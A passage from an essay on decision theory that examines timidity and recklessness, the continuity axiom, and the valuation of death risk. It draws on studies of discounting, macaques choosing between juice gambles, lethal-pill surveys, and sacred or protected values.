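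Ann accepts the first trade and refuses the second. Ten years are already so close to her ceiling that 90 more can't make up for another 0.1 per cent risk of death. Beckstead and Thomas call this pattern *timid*. At some point a timid person refuses any increase in the prize, however large, if it slightly lowers the chance of winning.

Ben accepts all 50,000 trades, because each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Beckstead and Thomas call him *reckless*, meaning he would give up any sure finite prize for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough one. Binding herself to a plan helps Ms. C avoid never leaving hell, which she agrees is the worst outcome. It would not help Ben, because he considers the last ticket the best.

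The only other possibility is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. These are the only options because, for a person who is never timid, some larger prize always makes up for a small cut in its probability. If she starts with a sure prize, finitely many such cuts can bring the probability down to one in a trillion, or as low as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure prize at the start, so she is reckless.

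For someone who maximises expected value, timidity and recklessness correspond exactly to having or lacking a ceiling. Each has costs, according to Beckstead and Thomas:

- A timid person's best choice can depend on events in remote places and times that she can't affect. If the total value of happy lives has a ceiling, for example, the worth of creating another one depends on how many already exist elsewhere.
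- A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however slim, to any finite good that she could have for certain. In gambles with infinitely many prizes, recklessness also conflicts with plausible rules about when one gamble is better than another.
- An agent who gives recklessness even a small chance of being right becomes reckless herself if she handles her moral uncertainty by expected utility.

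They leave the case for giving up transitivity largely to others, though they are not inclined to accept it.

They also find a ceiling harder to believe for bad outcomes than for good ones, since another year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad after many earlier ones. As a practical response to the devil, *Puzzles for Some* suggests letting a random device decide whether to take each trade. If the device accepts with probability 0.99, the person makes 99 trades on average, and a ticket after 99 trades works about nine times in ten. But the same difficulty then arises in choosing the probability.

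### What people say they would do in hell

In *Gambling with the devil*, Bertram (2003) put a version of Gracely's puzzle to readers of the blog Crooked Timber. On day n the devil tosses a coin n times and frees the player if at least one toss lands heads. Her chance of going free is therefore 1/2 on the first day, 3/4 on the second and 1 − 1/2ⁿ on day n.

One reader would have played at once, since only that offers a chance of avoiding torment entirely. Another would have played on day 4 or 5, a third after about five days and a fourth, going by gut feeling, after 30. If we treat these answers as careful calculations, playing on day 1 means freedom is worth at most four days of torment, playing on day 5 means it is worth between 32 and 64 days, and playing on day 30 means it is worth between one and two billion. It is hard to believe that the readers valued leaving hell so differently. They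 probably settled for odds that felt safe, or doubted that they could stand the pain. A few blog comments are only anecdotes, but they show that a stopping day is a poor measure of value unless we know how the person chose it.

People sometimes put off a pleasure because nothing forces them to take it now. In a study reported in 2010, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people certificates for coffee and cake at a local café. About 31 per cent of those whose certificates expired after three weeks used them, compared with 6 per cent of those who had two months. The cake did not improve with time, so this is procrastination rather than a preference for a better prize. Still, it suggests that the owner of the wine would not be alone in putting off a pleasure.

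### How delay lowers value

In experiments on *delay discounting*, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need to receive later to be as happy as with $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These answers imply that money has to grow by 233 per cent to be worth a one-year wait, but only by about 21 per cent a year to be worth a ten-year wait.

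With a constant discount rate, even an eternity in heaven has a finite value, as long as each day there is only finitely good. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would take Gracely's gamble on day 84, and the sum is the same as for the risk that the devil withdraws his offer. But Thaler's answers don't fit a constant rate. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic curve instead, on which a reward A after a delay D is worth

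A / (1 + kD),

where k measures the person's impatience. This curve falls quickly at first and then very slowly. If we add up the values of one good day, then the next, and so on forever, the total has no limit, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has none. A hyperbolic discounter would therefore put an infinite value on endless ordinary happiness. The experiments cover at most a few decades, so they can't tell us whether the curve keeps this shape over thousands of years.

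People also discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. If the rate kept falling towards zero as rewards grew, a large enough reward might be worth almost any wait. In 1997 Leonard Green and colleagues tested this with imaginary sums of up to $100,000. People discounted $25,000 less steeply than $100 or $2,000, but they discounted $100,000 at about the same rate as $25,000. This is evidence against the rate falling to zero, at least for money. It doesn't show that the value of money has a ceiling, because the discount rate can level off even if larger immediate rewards keep gaining value.

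### When people give up

Waiting experiments come closer to Ms. C's situation because people can change their minds as they go. In 2012 Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable had people wait for a token to become worth 15 cents. At any moment they could take one cent instead and move on to the next token. The session lasted ten minutes, so waiting for a slow token left less time for others.

For one group, the token was equally likely to mature at any point in the first 12 seconds. These people did best by always waiting, because the longer they had waited, the less time could remain. For another group, many tokens matured within a few seconds, but others took up to 90 seconds. A token that had not matured early would probably take a long time, so the best policy was to give up after about two seconds. The second group gave up sooner than the first, although the reward was the same. Differences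 in patience therefore don't necessarily reflect differences in how much people value the reward.

In a 2013 article, McGuire and Kable applied this to failures of self-control. Suppose a friend is late and you don't know why. After five minutes you might reasonably expect to wait another five, but after an hour you might expect to wait another hour. So you could start out willing to wait but later leave, without having become less patient or less fond of your friend.

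Their explanation is relevant to the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the late 1960s. An adult offers a young child one treat now, or two if the child waits until the adult returns. In many versions the child doesn't know how long that will be. In 1990 Mischel and two colleagues reported that, among 35 of the children, waiting time correlated with later scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlation was 0.42 for verbal scores and 0.57 for mathematics scores. Many people took this as evidence that early self-control leads to success.

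Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan tested the claim in 2018 with data on 918 children, focusing on 552 whose mothers had no university degree. The link between waiting at age four and achievement at 15 was about half as strong as in the original studies. It shrank by a further two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, early ability and the home environment. In 2024 Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed up 702 participants from the same project at age 26. Waiting time correlated at only 0.17 with years of education, and almost none of its links with adult outcomes remained significant after similar adjustments.

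These re-analyses concern what waiting predicts, and the experiment's design makes it hard to learn how much a child values a second treat. In the 2018 data, the adult returned after seven minutes, when more than half of the children were still waiting. The second treat was worth at least seven minutes of boredom and temptation to them, but we can't tell whether they would have waited eight minutes or eight hours. The reward also didn't grow during the wait, so no child had to decide whether to stay for an even better treat.

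The children who gave up are no easier to interpret, because a child who eats the first marshmallow may want the second one very much but doubt that it is coming. In 2013 Celeste Kidd and colleagues gave 28 children the test after an adult had either kept or broken a promise to bring them better art supplies. The children who had seen the promise kept waited about 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Those who had seen it broken waited about three minutes on average, and only one lasted the full time. A one-in-a-million daily doubt about the devil was enough to make Ms. C stop on day 999, even with heaven infinitely good, and the children who had just watched an adult break a promise had more reason for doubt than she did.

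## Small risks of death and the continuity axiom

The continuity axiom implies that anyone who would like ten more dollars should accept some small enough risk of death to get them. In a common version of the example, a person gives up a sure $40 for a gamble that pays $50 but carries a small risk of death. Some critics think no sane person would do this, however small the risk, and that the axiom is therefore absurd.

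Suppose someone counts her own death as a loss of $10 million and values smaller sums in proportion. If the gamble kills her with probability p, it is worth

50 × (1 − p) − 10,000,000 × p,

which is more than 40 as long as p is below about one in a million. At one in ten million the gamble is a bargain, since the risk costs her $1 and she gains $10.

The $10 million figure is plausible. Economists estimate such values mostly from choices in which people accept danger for money. For example, if workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed each year for an extra $500 in wages, they value a death at $5 million. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) cites a usual range of $1.7 million to $7 million, from studies published in the early 2000s.

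The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a more provocative version in 1966, with cents instead of dollars. If a death costs $5.5 million, someone should accept a risk of about five in a billion to get five cents instead of two. Arrow admitted that this kind of conclusion "may sound outrageous at first blush". But he also suggested replacing the cent at stake with a billion dollars, which makes it much less obvious that everyone would refuse.

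### The risks people already run

The usual reply is that people already run such risks. This is easier to check for driving than for crossing a street to pick up a banknote. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven, so someone who drives an extra mile to save $10 accepts a risk of death of roughly 1 in 80 million. That is worth it only if she values her life at less than about $800 million.

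This reply works only if the driver knows the risk. Hardly anyone could estimate their chance of dying on a one-mile trip to within a factor of a hundred. They can't learn it from experience either, because most people can drive an extra mile every day for a lifetime without a serious crash. The driver may just enjoy saving money and feel comfortable on the road, in which case she never weighed her life against the $10.

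Her alternatives also carry risk. She could fall down the stairs at home, and the money she saves might one day pay for a doctor. Someone who cared only about staying alive would still drive to buy food, so driving a mile doesn't by itself show that she places a finite value on her life.

However, ignorance of the risk explains one trip more easily than a lifetime of trips. If death were infinitely bad for her, even a slight suspicion that driving is dangerous would give her an overwhelming reason to look up the figures. She would also give up every trip she made only for pleasure, unless staying at home was just as dangerous. Very few people live like this. Everyday behaviour is therefore decent evidence against an infinite fear of death, although poor evidence of exactly how bad people consider death to be.

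### Two ways to fail

People who refuse the $50 gamble at any odds treat its worst outcome as too bad to risk. The patient Lehmann describes, who would have the operation at any chance of success, treats its best outcome as worth pursuing however small the chance.

If a patient expects to live three weeks without the operation and 40 years after a successful one, and values time in proportion to its length, she would accept the operation if its chance of success were above about 1 in 700. Surgeons rarely offer operations with worse odds, so in practice she might make the same choices as Lehmann's patient.

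In its two-probability form, continuity requires that some chance of the best outcome be high enough to make the gamble better than the middle option, and that some other chance be low enough to make it worse. The patient violates the second condition, and the person who refuses the $50 violates the first. Lehmann's axioms always require the first condition. They drop the second only when the best outcome *overrides* the middle one, which means that if the agent doesn't win the best prize, she doesn't care whether she gets the middle prize or something worse. His system therefore allows the patient's preferences but not those of someone who refuses $50 at any odds.

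### Four monkeys and some juice

In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) tested both conditions on four male macaques, with fruit juice as the reward. For each option, the height of a bar on a screen showed the amount of juice. The bar's width showed two monkeys the probability of getting the juice, and a partly shaded disc showed it to the other two. Training took months and more than 10,000 trials per monkey.

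The researchers first checked that the monkeys had orderly preferences. All four preferred a higher chance of a given amount to a lower chance of the same amount. In all 141 sets of three rewards they tested, a monkey that usually chose A over B and B over C also usually chose A over C.

In the main test, the best reward was 0.5 ml of juice, the middle one was 0.25 ml and the worst was nothing. A monkey repeatedly chose between a sure 0.25 ml and a gamble between 0.5 ml and nothing. The chance of winning the 0.5 ml varied from 10 to 90 per cent in steps of 10. To satisfy the axiom, the monkey had to choose the gamble more often as this chance rose, with significantly less than half of its choices going to the gamble at one or more of the chances and significantly more than half at another. The researchers then fitted a curve to the choices and took the chance at which it crossed 50 per cent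 as the *indifference point*.

All four monkeys passed for every set of rewards. In the example, an animal that maximised its average juice would switch to the gamble at 50 per cent. It would switch at 70 per cent if the sure amount were 0.35 ml, and at 62.5 per cent if the sure amount stayed at 0.25 ml and the best reward fell to 0.4 ml. The monkeys' indifference points also rose in both cases, as expected, but they differed between animals. For the two monkeys that the team studied most closely, predictions from average juice were typically off by 11 and 27 percentage points, compared with 3 and 5 for predictions from a fitted utility curve.

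These two monkeys also passed harder tests. In some, the middle option was itself a gamble, and in others the mixture had three possible outcomes. When the researchers raised the best reward by 0.01 ml at a time, the indifference point fell smoothly.

The results rule out lexical rankings, at least for these rewards. A monkey that compared amounts first would have chosen the gamble even with a 10 per cent chance of winning, while one that compared probabilities first would have chosen the sure juice even when that chance was 90 per cent. The indifference points drifted from day to day and fell by 2 to 10 percentage points during a session, perhaps because the monkeys had drunk more by then. The researchers could still locate them on any given day.

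Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues point out that no experiment could strictly have shown a violation. If a monkey had refused the gamble at 90 per cent, it might still have accepted at 99 per cent, or at 99.9, and ruling out every higher probability would take infinitely many tests. They suggest that a failure within the range of differences an animal can notice would still be worth reporting. Compliance is easier to show. For any three outcomes, experimenters need to find only one probability at which the animal refuses the gamble and another at which it accepts. But the result holds only for those three outcomes, and the worst outcome in these experiments was a small sip of juice or no juice.

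### The same trade-off in neurons

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, looked for this trade-off in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its part in fear. They recorded from neurons there while two male macaques saw a cue for the probability of juice and then a cue for its amount, without having to choose. The neurons' responses reflected each monkey's preferences, as measured in separate choice tests. If a monkey was indifferent between a small sure reward and a larger uncertain one, its neurons responded equally to both. When the monkeys had to choose, amygdala neurons combined probability and amount and also signalled which option the animal would take.

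We would expect this if the brain puts probability and amount on a single scale of value, as real-valued utility suggests. But it does not show that the monkeys need the amygdala to choose this way. According to the review *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation*, switching off the amygdala doesn't seem to impair choices between objects whose values are stable, whereas switching off the orbitofrontal cortex does. The review adds that the amygdala may still take part in such choices alongside other regions.

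### One pill in a billion

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had tested the continuity axiom in people, but there was some evidence on a closely related question. In February 1998, the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics were asked by e-mail to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal, and to say whether they would choose one and swallow it for a tax-free million francs (€152,450). Chanel and Chichilnisky report that 33 of the 64 who answered said no.

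By the usual calculation, anyone who refuses values her life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output by the paper's figures. Driving about 130 metres carries the same risk at the American accident rate.

In January 2009 the researchers asked the question again. They received replies from 57 of the original 64 people and from 63 newer members of the centre. Of these 120 people, 77 (64 per cent) refused. Among the 57 who answered both times, 12 had switched from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had a child in the meantime. One wrote that, with two children, they no longer wanted to add any risk, however tiny. A statistical model also linked changes of mind to being a woman and to being over 50, but only five of the 57 were over 50.

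None of these refusals breaks the continuity axiom, since a person who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk might accept a one-in-a-trillion risk. Some respondents clearly had a price. One would have accepted if close to absolute poverty, and three said the amount was not big enough, though a larger sum would not interest someone who thought death infinitely bad.

Another respondent, by then married with twins, was happy and wanted nothing more. If the money would add nothing to this person's life, any risk is a reason to refuse, and ordinary real-valued utility also predicts a refusal. The axiom doesn't apply, because it concerns only prizes better than what the agent already has.

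### Other reasons to say no

Respondents may have refused because they did not trust the offer, for example because they suspected that the pills had been miscounted. The survey did not ask about this, but we can estimate how much distrust a refusal would require. If someone values her life at €5 million, the money makes up for a risk of death of about 3 per cent, so to refuse she would have to believe that the pills were some 30 million times as dangerous as the e-mail stated. This overstates the distrust needed, because people usually demand much more money per unit of risk when the risk is large, and she might also doubt that she would be paid. Even so, mild distrust would not be enough, and the e-mail asked people to take the odds as given.

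A more serious problem is that the offer was imaginary. Respondents lost nothing by saying no in an e-mail, while turning down a real million francs could mean giving up a flat. Chanel and Chichilnisky reply that their colleagues had no reason to lie, and they cite a review of 74 experiments in which paying people usually made no difference to average performance. But doing a laboratory task well is not much like deciding whether to risk one's life for money. Some respondents may also not have wanted a colleague to think they would gamble with a family's happiness.

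It is also possible that people can't grasp a chance of one in a billion. Of these respondents, 84 per cent had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics, but understanding a probability doesn't guarantee that it affects the decision. Chanel and Chichilnisky suspect that those who refused focused on the frightening event and disregarded its probability, a tendency that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls *probability neglect*.

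Neglect of this kind can produce enormous estimates of the value of life even when no one has an infinite fear of death. Suppose a man would pay €50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which values his life at €5 million. If he would also pay €50 to remove a risk of 1 in a billion, because both seem like "a small chance of dying", the same calculation values his life at €50 billion. Surveys tend to find higher values of life when they ask about smaller risks. This pattern resembles scope insensitivity, in which people would pay similar amounts to save very different numbers of birds.

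One person's reason for switching to refusing supports this explanation. The reward had looked better as a million francs than it did in euros, although its purchasing power was about the same. The researchers asked only about odds of one in a billion. They could have tested for probability neglect by varying the odds, since a person who ignores probability should give the same answer at one in a thousand as at one in a trillion.

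### Forty years in a locked room

An earlier experiment by the same two researchers did let people name the odds. In Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), *The influence of fear in decisions*, 50 students received €15 each to imagine that kidnappers had locked them in a room with food, but nothing to do and no way to contact anyone. In this scenario, they could choose between lotteries over how long they would be held.

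The first task measured how bad the students found different lengths of detention. Each student filled in the number of months, x, that would make these two lotteries equally bad:

- a one-third chance of 3 months and a two-thirds chance of 2 months;
- a one-third chance of x months and a two-thirds chance of 1 month.

For someone who thinks each month is as bad as any other, x is 5. Repeating the question with 5 in place of the 3 gives 7, and continuing to substitute each new answer gives 9, and so on up to 15. Each step adds the same amount of disutility, even for students whose answers are less evenly spaced. In the second task, the students considered a gamble between the longest detention and 3 months. They named the chance of the longest detention that would make the gamble as bad as a certain detention of intermediate length.

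Then the students opened an envelope and found that the longest detention was now 40 years. The student in the example would have to say what chance of 40 years, with 3 months otherwise, is as bad as 9 months for certain. If every month is equally bad, the answer should be

(9 − 3) / (480 − 3) ≈ 1.3 per cent.

The researchers excluded eight students who had given inconsistent answers in the earlier tasks. Seventeen of the other 42 gave an answer within a factor of five of the one predicted for them. Six named a much higher chance, three of them around one half. Nine named a much lower chance, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The remaining ten wrote zero.

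To make small probabilities vivid, the researchers gave the students a scale running down to 1 in 10 billion, with examples of familiar events, and laid out sheets and boxes of paper to represent odds down to 1 in 100,000. Misunderstanding is therefore a weaker explanation here than for the pill. But one student reported being so terrified by the new lottery that their answer went from 100 per cent to zero, and then to not being sure at all.

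The nine very low answers don't count against real-valued utility. The prediction assumed, based on answers about detentions of a year or two, that the 400th month is as bad as the fourth. But a student confined to a room for forty years would lose her career and perhaps any chance of a family. If she thinks this is 20 times as bad as the prediction assumed, her answer should be about a twentieth of the predicted one.

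The ten zeros are the closest these experiments come to a violation. Taken literally, a zero means that 3 months for certain is exactly as bad as the longer sentence for certain, which contradicts what the same students had said earlier. More likely, they meant that no chance of 40 years was small enough to accept. The form required a number that made the two options equal, and someone without such a number could only write zero. But someone who would accept a chance of one in ten million could also have rounded it down to zero, since the instructions gave examples such as 16.5 per cent. A follow-up question offering a chance of one in a billion would have helped to distinguish these two kinds of respondent.

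### Extra weight on the worst case

Graciela Chichilnisky, an economist and mathematician, had already proposed a theory that allows for such answers. She asks that a ranking of gambles satisfy three axioms:

- **Linearity and continuity.** The ranking adds up utilities across the possible states of the world and changes only slightly when the gambles do. Two gambles count as close only if their utilities are close in virtually every state, so even an unlikely catastrophe puts them far apart.
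- **Sensitivity to rare events.** It is not the case that, for every pair of gambles, changes confined to events of small enough probability leave their order the same.
- **Sensitivity to frequent events.** Rare events do not settle every comparison by themselves.

The rankings that satisfy all three have the form

W = λ × (expected utility) + (1 − λ) × (a term that depends only on extreme or rare events),

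with λ strictly between 0 and 1. When the outcomes are finite in number, Chanel and Chichilnisky explain, this is similar to a weighted average of an option's expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome.

Take λ = 0.99 and return to the choice between $40 and $50. Let keeping the $40 have a utility of 0, getting $50 a utility of 10, and death a utility of −10,000,000. If the chance of death is tiny but not zero, the gamble is worth about

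0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000,000) ≈ −99,990.

The agent therefore refuses the gamble at any risk of death above zero. Its value jumps to 10 when the risk is removed entirely, so no probability of death would make it exactly as good as the $40. She violates the continuity axiom even though each outcome has a finite utility. So if ten people rejected every chance of 40 years in a room, that alone would not show that they considered that outcome infinitely bad.

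She would also accept a tiny risk of death for a prize of more than about $101,000. This matches the respondents who wanted a larger sum for the pill, whereas someone who assigned death infinite disutility would refuse any sum. It also means her price depends on the rest of the gamble, which Chanel and Chichilnisky regard as an advantage.

But this agent might die today even if she refuses the gamble. Death is then the worst outcome of both options, the extra penalties cancel, and she should accept any added risk below about one in a million, as in ordinary expected utility theory. The rule leads her to refuse only if she thinks of the $40 as perfectly safe. One of the three people who switched to accepting the pill seems to have stopped thinking of refusal as perfectly safe, having noticed that everyday life involves much bigger risks without such a high reward. Someone who thought death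 infinitely bad would not be persuaded by this comparison, because the pill would still add to the total risk.

Chanel and Chichilnisky say that the theory explains all 42 students' answers because λ can vary between people. It is close to 1 for those whose answers followed the earlier pattern, and lower for those who gave the 40 years extra weight. They suggest that the students who answered around one half were so frightened that the amygdala took over and produced a nearly random response, but they did not record brain activity. The experiment was not a strong test of the theory, which can accommodate a normal answer, a zero and a guess, and they themselves say that experiments can't test a theory definitively.

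### Monotone continuity

Chichilnisky's main target is *monotone continuity*, a condition that Arrow used. It concerns events that shrink to nothing. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the events "the game lasts more than 5 tosses", "more than 10 tosses" and so on shrink in this way, because each is part of the one before and no game that ends belongs to all of them. Suppose you prefer $50 to $40, but taking the $50 now means that you die if the game lasts more than n tosses. Monotone continuity requires you to still prefer the $50 with this risk to the $40 once n is large enough. With 20 tosses, the chance of death is about one in a million.

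The two papers present monotone continuity as a standard part of expected utility theory, and Chichilnisky proves that it is equivalent to insensitivity to rare events, as she defines it. But it isn't one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Their continuity axiom applies to gambles with stated probabilities and requires a point of indifference, whereas monotone continuity applies to events and requires that a preference stay the same when outcomes change only on small enough events.

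An agent can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom but violate monotone continuity. Suppose she believes that a number has been picked "at random" from all the whole numbers, so that each has probability zero. The events "the number is above 10", "above 1,000" and so on shrink to the empty set, yet she gives each of them a probability of 1. If death follows whenever the number is above n, she will refuse the altered $50 however large n is, which violates monotone continuity. She can still have finite utilities and trade off stated chances as von Neumann and Morgenstern require. Chichilnisky's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether people satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom. Someone who thinks death is infinitely bad violates both conditions.

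### From juice to death

The monkeys never risked losing more than a few drops of juice, and the largest reward was less than a millilitre. Monkeys unwilling to accept any risk of death for juice would have made the same choices. The experiments show that a primate brain can combine amount and probability into one value, but they don't show whether it does so for every kind of outcome.

The detention experiment is a reason for caution. In the first two tasks, the choices of all but one of the 42 students fitted expected utility theory or a version of it that lets people distort probabilities. By the researchers' count, 22 students' choices stopped fitting once 40 years of detention was a possible outcome, although only the ten answers of zero look like a refusal to trade at any odds. The monkeys whose amygdala neurons neatly traded off amount against probability had nothing to fear, and monkeys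 might also behave differently if the worst outcome frightened them.

Fear can also have a moderate, finite effect. The economist Kip Viscusi found in 2009 that people valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster.

Wild animals trade food against danger. Ecologists measure this by how much seed a rodent leaves in a tray when it moves on. Rodents commonly leave more in exposed places, where predators can catch them more easily, but they stay longer in such places if the tray is full. This looks like an exchange of risk for food at a finite rate, as the continuity axiom implies. However, a rodent could behave this way just by responding to cues such as open ground or the smell of a fox, without any idea that it could die.

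## Values that people say no amount of money can match

People refuse to trade some things besides life at any price. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who know both well would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of". He thought that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings were higher in this sense than those of the body.

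The words "which their nature is capable of" make Mill's claim weaker than the lexical priority it resembles, because a person can eat and drink only so much in a lifetime. Suppose the most bodily pleasure anyone could fit into a life is worth 1,000, and a lifetime's pleasure in poetry is worth 1,001. Mill's judges would then refuse to give up poetry for any amount of bodily pleasure they were capable of, even though both values are finite.

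In 1997 the philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a soul who can live either as the composer Joseph Haydn, for 77 years, or as an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but will live as long as the soul likes. Someone who would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived may still have ordinary real-valued utility with a ceiling, like Ann's. If n years as an oyster are worth n/(n + 1) and Haydn's life is worth 2, no number of years is enough. To find out whether she gives Haydn's pleasures lexical priority, we have to offer her a gamble, such as a choice between a million years as an oyster and a one-in-a-million chance of Haydn's life, with no life at all otherwise. With these utilities, the oyster's life is worth almost 1 and the gamble only 0.000002, so she takes the oyster's life, whereas someone who gave Haydn's pleasures lexical priority would gamble.

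### Torture and dust specks

The same question arises about harms. In a 2007 post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse to torture one person for 50 years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3↑↑↑3 people. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

Yudkowsky thought the specks were worse than the torture, and many of his readers thought the opposite. He later argued for his answer step by step. Torturing one person for 50 years is surely less bad than torturing 10¹⁰⁰ people for 50 years minus a second. That is less bad than torturing 10¹⁰⁰ times as many people for one second less. After about 1.6 billion steps, each victim suffers for only a second, and further steps can reduce that second to a speck of dust. The number of victims is still tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3. If "worse than"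 is transitive, the specks are worse than the torture.

Anyone who disagrees has to find a step at which more victims no longer make up for a slightly smaller harm. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2005 that it is enough if, at some step, a large group with the greater harm outweighs any number of people with the slightly lesser one. One person's suffering doesn't have to outweigh that of any number of people suffering almost as much.

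A reader can think the torture is worse without considering it infinitely bad. She may think that the badness of specks has an upper limit, as with the oyster's pleasures, or that it is unfair to make one person suffer so much when nobody else has more than a trivial complaint. Her attitude to risk is a better test of whether she considers the torture infinitely bad. Driving to a pharmacy to buy eye drops for a friend carries a slight risk of maiming a pedestrian, and hardly anyone thinks the driver should stay at home. In the late 1990s the philosopher Alastair Norcross used trips to buy headache medicine in a similar argument that enough headaches could outweigh a death.

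### The cost of strict priority

Under the continuity axiom, someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some tiny chance of immortality to get the green ones. When that example first appeared online, one reader replied that 1/3↑↑↑3 of a human life would be a good trade for the green socks.

Rejecting the axiom in favour of a strict lexical ranking also has a drawback. Suppose a woman ranks staying alive first and the colour of her socks second, and she prefers green to red. If the green pair is on the far side of the bedroom, and walking there adds one chance in a trillion of a fatal fall, she has to wear the red pair. Her colour preference can decide the matter only when her chance of survival is exactly the same either way, which will almost never happen because probabilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

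A defender of the ranking could say that she usually has no reason to think one pair of socks more dangerous than the other, so she can treat the risks as equal. But she could no longer do so once she learned anything relevant, such as that drivers notice red slightly sooner. She would also have a reason to look for such facts, because even a small chance of finding one would matter more to her than any amount of pleasure in wearing green. She could reply that she has more important dangers to investigate, which is true, but investigating those would also take priority over enjoying her socks.

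Many people would tell her to ignore such tiny risks. On this *threshold* view, survival takes priority only when the added risk of death is above some level, such as one in a million. Below that level, she weighs the risk against other goods as usual, so she can wear the green socks.

On both the threshold view and ordinary real-valued utility, she accepts small risks and refuses large ones, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ when the prize grows. If she values her life at $10 million, she will accept a risk of up to about one in a million for $10 and up to about one in 10,000 for $1,000. With the threshold, she stops at one in a million in both cases. Just below that risk, she strongly prefers the $1,000 gamble to refusing, and just above it she refuses. No risk makes the gamble exactly as good as refusing, so the threshold view violates continuity as well. But an experiment like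 the one with monkeys and juice could easily miss the violation, because she still accepts the gamble at some odds and refuses it at others.

### What a refusal can mean

Suppose Mary says no sum of money would make her agree to the felling of an ancient wood. If she gives woods lexical priority over money, she will also refuse any sum to expose the wood to extra risk, however slight. But she will fell one wood to save two others, since that leaves more of what she values most. If she only puts a very high price on the wood, a large enough sum or a small enough risk will change her mind.

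She may instead be following a moral rule against destroying woods. Such a rule governs what she does, not how many woods survive, so she may refuse to fell one even to save two. Or she may be protesting against the question, perhaps because she thinks the logging company should pay, and might answer a different version of it. Finally, she may want to look principled, to others or to herself. Her answer may then change when nobody is watching or when refusing means giving something up.

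### Taboo trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. People have good reason to want to look principled, and the researchers point out that this definition describes what people declare, which may differ from what they choose.

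In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on the hospital's other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. The researchers combined readers' judgements into a scale of outrage from 1 to 7. Robert averaged 5.41 if he spent the money on the other needs and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. Even when he saved Johnny, readers condemned him more if he found the decision hard and took a long time over it (3.43) than if he found it easy (1.51). In another version, Robert had only one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, and readers thought better of him if he took his time.

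Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that some relationships require people to deny that certain comparisons are possible. A father who works out what his daughter is worth in dollars has already failed as a father, even if he decides not to sell. People therefore have a social reason to reject such offers quickly, whether or not they have a price. But the experiment doesn't show whether they have one, because the researchers never varied the sum or Johnny's chance of survival. Readers who gave lives lexical priority would also have wanted to know how many other patients the equipment and the doctors would save.

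What people consider beyond price also depends on their politics. In another experiment, students from campus political groups rated routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and the buying and selling of things like votes, organs and adoption rights. The trade in votes, organs and the like provoked far more outrage on average (4.48 against 2.68), but the 12 libertarians expressed hardly any. Part of the resistance may come from the unit of measurement. According to *What's bad is easy*, Tetlock's taboos typically arise when someone asks people to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars.

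Adding money can even make an offer worse. Before Israel removed its settlements from Gaza in 2005, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) surveyed Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza about hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up land. Settlers who thought that giving up land was never permissible reacted more angrily when the deal also included a large payment to Israel, and less angrily when it included a painful symbolic concession by the Palestinians. Lexical priority for land doesn't predict the reaction to the payment, because someone who ranks land first and money second should prefer the deal with the payment when both deals give up the same land. The settlers seem to have objected to selling the land as well as to losing it.

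### Protected values

Psychologists also use the term *protected values* for values that resist trade-offs. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, trace them to moral rules about action, in that people care about taking part in a transaction, not only about its consequences. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, explain that people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the company or anyone else.

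Baron and Leshner also asked 63 people about eight cases in which they could sacrifice some of a good to save more of it. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Someone who ranked the number of surviving species above everything else should accept the loss of up to 19 species to save 20. On average, people would sacrifice a little under half as many as they saved, and those with protected values tended to accept less than the others. These answers fit a rule against causing harm better than they fit lexical priority.

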